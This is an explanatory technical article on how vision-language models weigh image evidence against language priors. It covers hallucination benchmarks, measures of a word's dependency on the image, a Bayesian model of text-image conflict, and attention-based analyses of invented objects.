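# How Vision-Language Models Weigh an Image Against What They Expect: Internal Evidence and Its Use for Detecting Hallucination

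## How does a vision-language model answer, and what competes with the image?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. Given a photograph and a question about it, the model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, as a text-only chatbot does. People use these models to caption pictures, read charts and scans, and answer questions about what a camera records. The models also produce text that the image does not support. Researchers call this hallucination, or object hallucination when the model names an object that is not in the image.

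Some of these errors are failures of perception, as when an object is tiny or blurred. Others come from language training. Strawberries are red in the model's training text, so "red" is a likely answer to a question about a strawberry's colour even without an image, and it is correct for nearly every real photograph. An answer is grounded if it depends on the relevant content of the image. Researchers cannot tell whether a correct answer about an ordinary picture is grounded from the answer alone, so they have to change the picture or look inside the network to find out.

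### From the picture to the next word

A vision-language model might be shown a picture of a blue strawberry and asked, "What colour is this strawberry?" The picture is a counterfactual image, meaning one altered to contradict common knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses Visual-Counterfact, a dataset of 469 such images showing everyday objects in the wrong colour, including a blue strawberry.

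A vision encoder, which is a neural network, first cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder also passes information between patches, so each patch's vector contains some information about the others. A much smaller network, the projector, then converts each vector into an image token, which is a vector in the format that the language model takes as input. An encoder that cuts a 336-pixel square into 14-pixel patches yields 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. The question is split into text tokens, each a word or part of a word with its own vector, and the language model processes the image and text tokens as one sequence. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the open LLaVA models among those with this design, and Flamingo among the alternatives, which bring the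 image in through separate cross-attention layers.

The sequence now passes through the decoder, a stack of layers that makes up most of the language model. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + f_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, $a_t^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and $f_t^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of its feed-forward block. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, with weights that sum to one, so a head that puts 0.6 of its weight on image tokens has 0.4 left for everything else. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so only attention can carry the blue of the patches to the last position, where the answer forms.

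At that last position the output layer turns the final vector into a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}}$$

If "blue" scores one point higher than "red", it is about 2.7 times as probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. By the time the model scores the tokens, the influences favouring each word have been combined in the same vector, and the output alone does not show which of them came from the image.

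The push towards "red" comes from how developers build these models. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe three steps. Developers train the vision encoder and the language model separately, then align the two on pictures with captions, then tune the combined model on instructions about images. The language model has trained on an enormous amount of text before it receives any pictures. Its language prior is what it would tend to say without the image.

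### Three rivals to the image

The term "language prior" refers to more than one thing, and a false statement in the prompt can mislead even a model that has no strong prior.

Kitchens usually contain microwaves, so a model describing a kitchen is likely to mention one whether or not the picture shows it. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that captioning models that hallucinate more tend to make errors driven by language priors. Li and colleagues looked for the pattern in early chat-style models, using MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. In pictures with a dining table, on average 56 to 66% of the objects that four models invented were among the ten kinds that most often appear with a dining table. Ten kinds chosen at random would account for about 13%. However, this comparison does not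 cleanly separate the effect of often appearing with a dining table from that of being common overall, because the ten most frequent kinds in the whole collection made up 42 to 55% of the invented objects, and the two lists may well overlap.

Memorised facts about an object, such as that strawberries are red or chickens have two legs, can also compete with the image. They are distinct from expectations about the object's usual surroundings. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models learn such visual facts from text alone. The tests with strawberry pictures ask either what colour the pictured object is or what colour such objects usually are. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* analyses only cases where the model answers both questions correctly for the recoloured picture. Its results therefore describe models that can identify the blue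 in the picture and answer "red" when asked for the usual colour, which is not quite the same as a model saying "red" by mistake.

The prompt can also contain a false statement, as when it mentions four flowers and the picture shows three. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) tests such conflicts by pairing each image with a passage of one or two sentences that might plausibly accompany it but supports a different answer. Each passage has five progressively weaker versions. Following the text is not always a fault, because captions often carry information that the image lacks.

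A finding about one of these rivals need not hold for another, because they reach the answer by different routes. Attention heads can copy a false claim from the text tokens in the input, whereas a memorised fact is stored in the network's parameters and needs a cue to retrieve it. That cue need not be a word. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their counting questions and saw almost no change in the answers, so recognising the animal in the picture was apparently enough to retrieve its usual number of legs. Wording did change the answer in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), which keeps the image and the meaning of a sentence fixed and rewords the sentence to make the competing word less likely. In one case the prior probability of "nose" fell from 0.998 to 0.148 and the answer changed from "nose" to "face".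 In another, a fall from 0.953 to 0.867 was enough to change "tube" to "child". These cases come from ten showcase examples, which establish that rewording can change the answer but not how often it does.

Benchmark scores also diverge. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 89.4% on VLind-Bench, whose yes/no questions contain a biased statement, while the best of the five models scored 20.25% on the paper's own neutral counting questions. The tests also differ in format and difficulty, so the gap does not isolate the effect of what competes with the image, but it does make it hard to treat "resists the prior" as a single ability.

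### Scoring hallucination

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for captions. It compares the objects in a caption with the objects that annotators found in the picture, and it comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

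Suppose a model writes two one-sentence captions. One names a sink, an oven, a refrigerator and a microwave, but its image has no microwave. The other names a dog and a frisbee, both of which are in its image. CHAIR$_i$ is 1/6 and CHAIR$_s$ is 1/2.

CHAIR is sensitive to things that have little to do with hallucination. When Li and colleagues changed the instruction from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR$_i$ rose from 14.8% to 30.2%, and its average caption length grew from 36 to 99 words. InstructBLIP scored best, with captions of about eight words. CHAIR also matches words to objects crudely. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had to filter out cases such as "orange", which the procedure flagged as an invented fruit when the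 caption meant the colour.

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It asks yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. Its three versions choose the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often occur with those in the picture. The last version, called "adversarial", tests directly for the microwave-in-a-kitchen error. In 2023 the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random version and scored 54%, barely better than chance. POPE and CHAIR are not interchangeable for studies of model internals, because a POPE answer is a single token, while the captions that CHAIR scores are many tokens long.

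A hallucination detector gives each object that a model mentions a number, with higher numbers for more suspicious objects. Black-box detectors use only the model's outputs or output probabilities, while white-box detectors also use its internal states or attention. Someone must choose a threshold for flagging objects, but two metrics evaluate a detector without fixing one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object receives a higher number than a randomly chosen real one. AUPRC averages precision (the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated) as the threshold falls and the detector catches more hallucinated objects.

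Suppose a detector ranks ten objects by suspicion, and the two hallucinated ones come first and fourth. Pairing each hallucinated object with each of the eight real ones gives 16 pairs. The first-ranked object ranks above all eight real objects and the fourth-ranked above six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Precision is 1/1 at the first hallucinated object and 2/4 at the second, so AUPRC, computed as the average of these, is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however rare hallucination is, but its AUPRC equals the hallucination rate, here 0.2. In the captions that Chen and colleagues collected from six open models, that rate ran from 15 to 26%, so an AUPRC of 0.5 there is well above chance.

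### High scores with most of the picture gone

Current open models score about 95% on POPE. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the image models need to reach such scores by randomly deleting image tokens before the decoder received them. With 75% of the tokens gone, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%, and two larger models showed no steady decline.

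On its own, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because patches exchange information inside the encoder and the remaining quarter of the tokens can hold traces of the rest. When Lan and colleagues instead blacked out 75% of the picture before encoding, seven models lost 14 to 19 points but still scored 76 to 81%. With no image, they fell to roughly chance, so their answers clearly depend on the picture.

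In more informative tests on single objects, the researchers took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and painted the object black. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" to 99% of these questions before the change and 94% after it. The black shape keeps the object's outline, which might explain part of this result. But when an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still said the original object was present in 27 to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene evidently supported the answer. A good POPE score therefore shows that a model used something in the picture, but not necessarily the object it was asked about.

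### Counting legs on a three-legged bird

Pictures that contradict the expected answer avoid this problem, because the prior and the image then lead to different answers. Vo and colleagues built such a test, VLMBias, by pairing neutral questions ("How many legs does this animal have?") with altered pictures, such as birds with three legs, shoe logos with an extra stripe, flags missing a star, and chessboards missing a piece. They tested five of the strongest models of spring 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). All five answered every question correctly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% overall and 2.12% on animals. Across all the altered pictures, 75.70% of their answers were the expected wrong ones.

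The average overstates the models' accuracy because one of the seven categories, optical illusions, uses yes/no questions. Random guessing would score 50% on these, and the models scored 51%. The mean for the other six categories is about 11%.

Poor counting explains little of the animal result, at least in small models. According to *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two Qwen2.5-VL models that score 0% on the altered animals score nearly perfectly on a version of the counting task without the bias. Removing the background from the pictures also raised the average score of the five strong models from 17% to 38%, although what they had to count had not changed. But people under time pressure scored from about 45% to 96% on VLMBias, so some of its items are hard to answer quickly.

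*CounterCount* is a cleaner test in this respect. It pairs 554 altered pictures with ordinary versions of the same subject and mostly keeps the counts small. Humans scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. The 16 models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested averaged 91.6% and 49.5%, and in 77% of their errors on altered pictures they gave the subject's usual count. They gave the usual count about two times in three when a part had been removed, but 22 to 36% of the time when one had been added. Telling the models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what they saw raised their average on altered pictures to just 53.8%.

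The 16 include GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest closed models in any of these tests. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but dropped to 47.5% on altered ones. Both closed models scored lower on altered pictures than the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the closed models with reasoning switched off, which is not how people use such models on hard questions. Letting four open models reason first added only 3.8 points on average. It is unknown whether the strongest closed models of late 2026 would gain more from reasoning. The rise from 17% on VLMBias to about 50% here is not good evidence of progress, since the pictures, edits and questions all differ.

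Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, report a similar drop between original and counterfactual pictures, from 78.3% to 46.7% for GPT-5 and from 70.7% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Their main prompts state the usual fact before asking the question, so these figures don't separate the effect of the memorised fact from that of the misleading prompt.

A few worked examples in the prompt can help a model answer from the image instead of its prior. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL 235B sixteen other pictures with correct answers before the test picture. Accuracy rose by 27.2 points on counterfactual images and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The gain was almost entirely on images where the prior was wrong, so the examples must have done more than teach the answer format.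 Vo and colleagues found no benefit from examples, and some reasoning models generated text questioning whether the examples were valid. Wang and colleagues used a balanced mix of answers and of ordinary and altered pictures, and their gains were much smaller in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The choice of examples and the model therefore probably both matter.

Strong models still rely on the image in some tasks. *LabOPBench* (2026) tests judgments about laboratory situations, where common knowledge offers no ready answer. On a set of 100 questions in organic synthesis, replacing the right images with mismatched ones cut scores from 43.5 to 19.5% for GPT-5.5, from 39.0 to 17.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43.7 to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Part of the drop may come from wrong images misleading the models, but that too would mean the answers depended on the image. The error with the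 three-legged bird seems to require a familiar subject and a confident expectation about it.

All of these tests examine models from the outside. Closed models such as GPT-5.6 Luna do not expose their internal states, so most studies of internals use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* calls models with 3 to 10 billion parameters the standard testbed for this kind of conflict. Wang and colleagues tested the behaviour of models with up to 235 billion parameters, but examined the internals only of models with up to about 32 billion. Open and closed models fail in much the same way on *CounterCount*, which is some reason to expect internal findings from open models to apply to closed ones. But two networks can make the same mistake through different internal processes, and so far nobody outside the companies can check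 whether the findings apply.

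## How much does a given word depend on the image?

The most direct way to test whether a word came from the image is to change the image and check whether the model is still likely to produce the word. Lan and colleagues did this for yes/no answers by painting over objects. The same comparison works for each word of a long answer and requires no theory of what happens inside the network.

Removing the image can therefore serve as a check on methods that look inside the model, because a signal that is supposed to track the image should change when the image is gone. Chen and colleagues applied this check to hallucination detectors by replacing each image with a blank one while keeping the original captions and labels. Most detectors got much worse, as they should. Two still performed well on three older models, apparently because their scores depended on a word's position in the caption.

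### Removing the image and keeping the text

Visual dependency is the shift in the next-token distribution when the image is removed or masked. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, define it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$S_t = \sum_w p(w \mid I, q, o_{<t}) \, \ln \frac{p(w \mid I, q, o_{<t})}{p(w \mid I', q, o_{<t})}$$

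Here $I$ is the image, $I'$ is a version without useful information, $q$ is the question, and $o_{<t}$ is the text the model has already written. The model first writes its answer with the real image. Researchers then feed the same answer back with the image altered or missing, and compare the two distributions at every position. The second run takes a single pass because the text already exists.

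Suppose the model is about to name the colour of a blue strawberry. Without the image it gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "blue" 0.1, and with the image these are reversed. The dependency is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A word such as "is" depends much less on the image. If its probability is 0.99 with the image and 0.98 without, and a single alternative takes the rest, the same sum gives about 0.003 nats, less than 1/500 of the colour word's score.

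Because the earlier text is kept fixed, a word that came indirectly from the image can still score low. If the answer already contains "a blue strawberry", for example, the model can produce "blue" again by copying it. Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, provide evidence that text can stand in for a picture in this way. They removed the diagrams from geometry problems, put short facts about each diagram in the prompt, such as the length marked on a side, and then altered those facts. Predictions at the most image-dependent tokens shifted over 17 times as much, on average, as predictions elsewhere. A low score therefore means only that the image adds little to what the text so far provides.

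### What to put in the picture's place

No replacement for the image is neutral. Each one changes something besides the visual content or leaves some of that content behind.

| Replacement | What stays the same | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (drop the image tokens) | Question and earlier text | The sequence shortens and text tokens change position; some models reject the input or refuse to answer |
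| Uniform grey or black picture | Number and position of tokens | The model may respond to the blank picture itself |
| Random noise | Number and position of tokens | Noise is unlike ordinary pictures |
| Random patches blacked out | Part of the content | The remaining patches may be enough for the answer |
| Mask over the relevant region only | The rest of the scene | The mask's outline and the surroundings can still suggest the answer |

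Dropping the image tokens comes closest to the definition of a language prior, and Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Not All Tokens See Equally*. But some models don't accept input without an image, so Lan and colleagues' "no image" condition uses an all-black picture.

The choice of what replaces the image can reverse the conclusion. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) used vision-language models to steer simulated vehicles and drones. SmolVLM, a small open model, kept its original action on 90% of frames when a grey picture replaced the camera image, but on only 10% when there was no picture. The first result suggests that the model hardly uses the camera image, while the second suggests that it depends on it almost completely. The second figure is hard to interpret because removing the picture also changes the prompt,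 which then refers to a picture that isn't there.

Using grey pictures for comparison also causes problems. When one model in the same study produced an action, its choice did not depend on the picture at all. The model still appeared to depend strongly on the image, because its output was unusable on 54 of 144 grey frames and on only 1 of 144 real ones. In a separate test with a simulated rover, Gemma 4 chose to stop on all 5,000 steps with a blank picture and on 82% of steps with the real one.

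*Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) instead uses noise matched to the mean and variance of each colour channel in the original image. The noise preserves the sequence length and token positions while removing recognisable objects, though some decodable signal may survive.

Huang and colleagues black out each 14-pixel patch with a probability of one half. They also tried noise, blur and a solid grey picture, but preferred random patches because models trained with the resulting scores averaged 57.5%, against 56.4 to 56.5% for the others. This result supports using random patches in training, but it is little evidence of which method measures dependency best. As the POPE tests with blacked-out pictures showed, a half-visible picture will often support the same answer, and the measured dependency will then be too low. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026),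 which masks 25, 50 and 75% of an 8 × 8 grid, similarly notes that an answer that stays the same under the mask may still rest on the evidence that remains visible.

Masking only the relevant region is the most specific test, but it requires knowing which region that is. Masking an area of equal size elsewhere in the image is a useful control because it shows how much of the change comes from masking anything at all.

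Any comparison of written answers also needs a baseline for random variation, since models served over the internet can give different answers to identical input. de Curtò and colleagues found that one model changed its action on 77% of frames when the picture turned grey, but also on 79% when it received the same picture twice. A conventional significance test had still given $p < 10^{-4}$. Comparing probabilities, as the KL measure does, avoids the noise from sampling an answer, but is possible only for models that expose them.

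### A few tokens carry most of the dependency

Huang and colleagues measured how much each token depended on the image in solutions Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote to mathematics problems whose key information is in a diagram. Most tokens scored close to zero, and the number of tokens fell roughly exponentially as dependency rose.

Cho and colleagues measured this for geometry problems. They dropped the image, kept the text fixed and ranked the tokens within each written solution by their dependency on the image. The top 3% of each solution, rounded up, came to 33,180 of 1,050,423 reasoning tokens, or 3.2%. These tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total dependency, so their average score was nearly 90 times that of the other tokens. The true concentration is probably a little lower, because the scores are noisy estimates of the KL divergence and ranking by them puts some overestimates in the top group.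 Geometry may also be an extreme case, since a solution uses a few lengths and angles from the diagram and the rest is calculation. A caption has proportionally more words that name things in the picture.

The high scores mostly go to words one would expect to depend on the image. In solutions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Ye and colleagues found higher average dependency for numbers, geometric terms, verbs and adjectives than for function words. They also had GPT-5 mark the words that can't be properly inferred without the image, and these scored higher than the rest.

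In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the 40% of tokens that depend most on the image include even "Since" and "Therefore", which describe nothing in the diagram. The distribution is so skewed that a 40% cutoff probably includes many tokens that depend little on the image. An image can also change what kind of sentence is likely to come next, which shifts the probability of a connecting word.

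A word's dependency on the image is also different from the model's uncertainty about the word. For example, a model may assign the number 25 a probability close to 1 with the diagram but a very low probability without it. The number then has high dependency and low entropy (a measure of how spread out the next-token distribution is), so a method that searches for uncertain words would miss it.

### Low dependency is not error, and high dependency is not accuracy

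Suppose the strawberry in the picture is an ordinary red one. The model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 without the image and 0.95 with it, so dependency is only about 0.02 nats. The answer is right, and the network may have encoded the colour well, but dependency is low whenever the image and the prior agree. Now suppose the model misreads a blue strawberry as purple. The image has moved the distribution far from "red", so dependency is high even though the answer is wrong.

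Ye and colleagues found that hallucinated object words in captions depended less on the image on average than truthful ones. This fits the idea that language priors produce many of the hallucinations. But the two groups could still overlap heavily, so this result alone does not give a usable threshold for single words.

In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 500 photographs, then fed the captions back in without the image tokens. At each token, they compared the scores of the highest-scoring object in the photograph and the highest-scoring object not in it. Over all tokens, present objects led with the image (24.49 to 20.24) and absent objects led without it (22.66 to 21.83), so the image mattered in general. At the 190 tokens where the model named an absent object, absent objects led both with the image (36.44 to 32.00) and without it (35.23 to 30.26).

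The wrong object led by a similar margin with and without the image. Its lead with the image was expected, since these tokens were selected because the model favored an object absent from the image, but its lead without the image is informative. The language prior is a likely explanation, though the earlier part of the caption was written with the image available and may itself have made the wrong object more likely.

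In long reasoning, *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) found more tokens that depended heavily on the image in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. In incorrect solutions, the image tended to influence the next-token distribution without making the model more certain. Incorrect solutions also averaged 547 tokens, compared with 418 for correct ones. Harder problems could produce both longer solutions and more errors, so the comparison doesn't establish that low dependency on the image caused the mistakes.

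A model can also depend on one aspect of a picture but not another. In the driving tests, Gemma 4-12B and Qwen3.5-9B judged whether another vehicle was dangerously close with about 86% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on close and distant vehicles). De Curtò and colleagues then reflected the pictures across the lane axis, which should swap "left" and "right" in the models' answers. Gemma made the swap in none of its 43 directional decisions, and Qwen made it in about 10% of its 93. A single dependency score would not separate the ability to judge closeness from the ability to tell left from right.

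### When the passage and the picture disagree

A KL score also mixes the strength of the visual evidence with the weight the model gives it. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, by Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, separates the two when a picture conflicts with a passage of text. The method comes from research on how people combine conflicting information from different senses.

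Take a traffic light that is green in the picture and red according to the passage. The model's preference can be written as log-odds:

$$s = \ln \frac{P(\text{red})}{P(\text{green})}$$

A positive $s$ favours the passage, and a negative $s$ favours the picture. The researchers measure $s$ with the question alone ($\pi_0$), with the passage added ($s_T$), with the picture added instead ($s_V$), and with both added ($s_J$). The evidence from the passage is the change in $s$ when the passage is added, $e_T = s_T - \pi_0$. The evidence from the picture is likewise $e_V = s_V - \pi_0$, which is normally negative.

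Under Bayes' rule, an observer who treats the two sources as independent, given the answer, adds their evidence to the prior. Barua and colleagues keep the addition but let a model overweight or underweight each source:

$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

An unbiased observer has $\beta_T = \beta_V = 1$. The evidence varies across examples, but the two weights are fixed for a given model and dataset.

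To test the equation, they assembled 2,765 conflicts involving scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred the pictures at six levels and replaced the passage's words at six levels, from none to all, giving 36 combinations. The models favoured the passage more as blur increased, and the picture more as more words were replaced. The shift was usually gradual, but on scanned documents the mildest blur was enough to turn Qwen3.5-4B from the picture to the passage, presumably because it made small print illegible.

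They fitted the weights using only the 11 combinations with at most one degraded source, then predicted new examples in the 25 combinations where both were degraded. The equation explained 80 to 86% of the variance in log-odds for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and 69% for Gemma3-4B. Following the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, and adding the evidence without fitted weights explained 14 to 32 points less. Including a term for interaction between the sources explained almost no additional variance. The weights also worked almost as well on pictures with blacked-out pixels and passages that gave weaker support. This is strong evidence that the models' preferences are roughly additive. It does not show that the network adds the two sources at any particular place, since attention can mix text and image at any layer.

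The equation explains how a model can follow the text while weighting vision more heavily. With clean inputs, the passage supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the picture in every model and dataset, as one might expect when the passage states the answer outright. For Qwen3.5-4B on real-world scenes, the average evidence was 4.768 from the passage and −1.653 from the picture, the prior was −0.102, and the fitted weights were 0.477 and 0.707:

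$$0.477 \times 4.768 - 0.707 \times 1.653 - 0.102 \approx 1.0$$

That is odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the passage, even though the model gives the picture nearly one and a half times as much weight per unit of evidence. If both weights were 1, the odds would be about 20 to 1. Counting only how often the model's answer agrees with the passage would suggest a bias towards text, when the model is actually biased towards the picture.

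GLM-4.6V-Flash also favours vision, but Gemma3-4B weights vision and text about equally or leans towards text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B favours text in the main fit. For Gemma and Qwen, the size and sometimes the direction of the bias change when the fit uses averages instead of individual examples.

The picture may have less influence partly because the models misread it. Given only the picture, they preferred its answer in 69 to 91% of cases, compared with 92 to 96% when given only the passage. The log-odds also don't fully predict what a model ends up saying. When the models reasoned in writing first, their choices matched the predicted side 75 to 82% of the time. The experiments degrade passages and pictures but do not vary memorised facts, so it is unclear whether a fact such as the usual colour of strawberries would enter the equation as neatly as $\pi_0$ does. The results for Qwen3.5-4B give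 some reason for doubt, since its prior had only 53 to 66% of the expected influence when the researchers let that weight vary as well.

### Which part of the picture mattered?

Visual dependency measures, with one number per word, how much the word depends on the whole image, while input attribution divides the credit for an answer among image patches, or between the image and the text.

Occlusion covers one image patch at a time and measures how far the answer's probability falls. It takes one model run per patch and misses duplicated evidence. If a picture shows two blue strawberries, covering either one may leave the probability of "blue" unchanged.

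Gradient methods compute how steeply the answer's score changes with each pixel or image token, which takes only one backward pass through the network. However, a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the input, and it can be close to zero even at the patches that made the model assign the answer a high score. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

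Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The value of a patch $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the $n$ patches:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of patches, $S$ is a subset of $N$ without patch $i$, and $v(S)$ is the answer's score when only the patches in $S$ are visible. The values add up to the difference between the score with the full image and the score with no patches visible. An exact calculation requires scoring every possible subset, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

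In the Qwen3.5-4B example, adding the picture to the bare question moves the log-odds by 1.65 towards the picture's answer. Adding it after the passage moves them by 3.66, according to the fitted equation. With only two inputs, picture and passage, the picture's Shapley value is the average of these two shifts, 2.66. This average is a convention more than a measurement, since the picture's effect depends on what else is in the prompt.

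A heat map centred on the strawberry looks convincing whether or not the network used those patches. The usual test of faithfulness is deletion, which removes patches in order of their ranking and checks whether the answer's probability falls faster than it does for a random order. Another test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, since a map that stays the same cannot reflect anything the network learned. Deleted patches must be replaced with something, so the choice between grey, black and noise affects the deletion test too. Deletion also favours occlusion, which computes nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

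## What does attention to image tokens show?

Attention weights give another map of where an answer came from. They need no extra model runs, because the network computes them anyway as it writes. At position $t$, an attention head turns the running vector into a query $q_t$, and it turns the vector at each position $j$ up to $t$ into a key $k_j$. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets:

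$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The head then adds a weighted sum to the residual stream:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j} \, W h_j$$

The learned matrix $W$ determines what the head copies from each vector $h_j$. The visual attention ratio is the sum of the weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ over all image tokens.

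Suppose a head can attend to two image tokens, one on a blue strawberry and one on the table under it, and to two text tokens. If the match scores are 2, 0, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.61, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.08, and the visual attention ratio is 0.69.

Whether 0.69 is high depends on the length of the sequence. With 576 image tokens and 60 text tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over all tokens would have a ratio of about 0.9.

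### The case for too little attention

A common explanation for invented objects is that the model attends too little to the image when it names them, so the language prior determines the word. Much later work starts from the evidence in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 photographs in detail, then compared 4,397 mentions of real objects with 1,842 mentions of invented ones. For real objects, the share of attention on image tokens stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26 of the model's 32. For invented objects, it was clearly lower in layers 5 to 18.

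Averaging the ratio over heads and summing it over those 14 layers gives a detection score with an AUROC of 0.74. This means that when a real object is paired with an invented one, the invented object received more attention in about a quarter of pairs. The score's average precision of 0.88 sounds better than it is, because Jiang and colleagues count real objects, which make up 70% of the sample, as the positive class.

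They also trained a small classifier on the separate ratios of all heads, and tried to reduce hallucination by raising attention to the image while the model wrote. They did both for four ranges of layers:

| Layers | AUROC of the classifier | Captions with an invented object, after raising attention | Share of mentioned objects that are invented, after raising attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.896 | 31.0% | 10.4% |
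| 5–18 | 0.902 | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| 19–26 | 0.873 | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| 27–31 | 0.843 | 53.4% | 15.7% |

Without the change, 53.0% of captions contained an invented object, and 15.6% of the mentioned objects were invented. The change halved the first figure, which is the best evidence for the common view because it comes from changing attention and not just observing it. But besides raising total attention to the image, the change pulls the heads towards the same patches, because it adds to each image token's score the average size of that token's scores across all heads. And in layers 19 to 26, where attention to the image is also normally high, increasing it hardly helped.

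The classifier does almost as well with the first five layers as with the middle ones, which makes the result less specific to the middle layers than the paper's title suggests. Invented objects also tend to come late in a caption, when attention to the image is lower for any word, so the classifier could partly be learning a word's position.

Jiang and colleagues also noticed that heads attend to different objects when the model invents one. The heads they plotted in layers 5 to 18 all attended to the bus when the model correctly wrote "bus", but their attention was split among different objects when it wrote "people" and there were none. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a similar pattern over many words, with the average attention map more spread out for invented objects than for real ones. They also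 found that the 30% of words with the lowest visual attention ratio are invented markedly more often than the rest.

### Layers and routes

Attention to the image varies a great deal with layer depth. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) measured it while the open model InternVL2-76B described 80 photographs. Image tokens received a large share of attention in the first few layers, then much less, with a moderate rise in layers 20 to 40. Over 60% of all attention went to the prompt, which made up less than 5% of the tokens and only asked for a description.

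The early peak probably has little to do with the question. *SAGE* (2026) reports that early and final layers attend to nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with it. Attention maps also look most sensible in the middle layers. Kaduri and colleagues examined 231 objects that InternVL2-76B described, and for almost 73% of them, the peak of attention in the middle layers fell on the object or within one image token of it.

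Researchers test whether a connection matters by blocking it. This method, called attention blocking or attention knockout, sets the match score between chosen positions to minus infinity, so the weight becomes zero and the remaining weights grow until they again sum to one. In the example above, blocking the strawberry token raises the weight of the first text token from 0.22 to 0.58.

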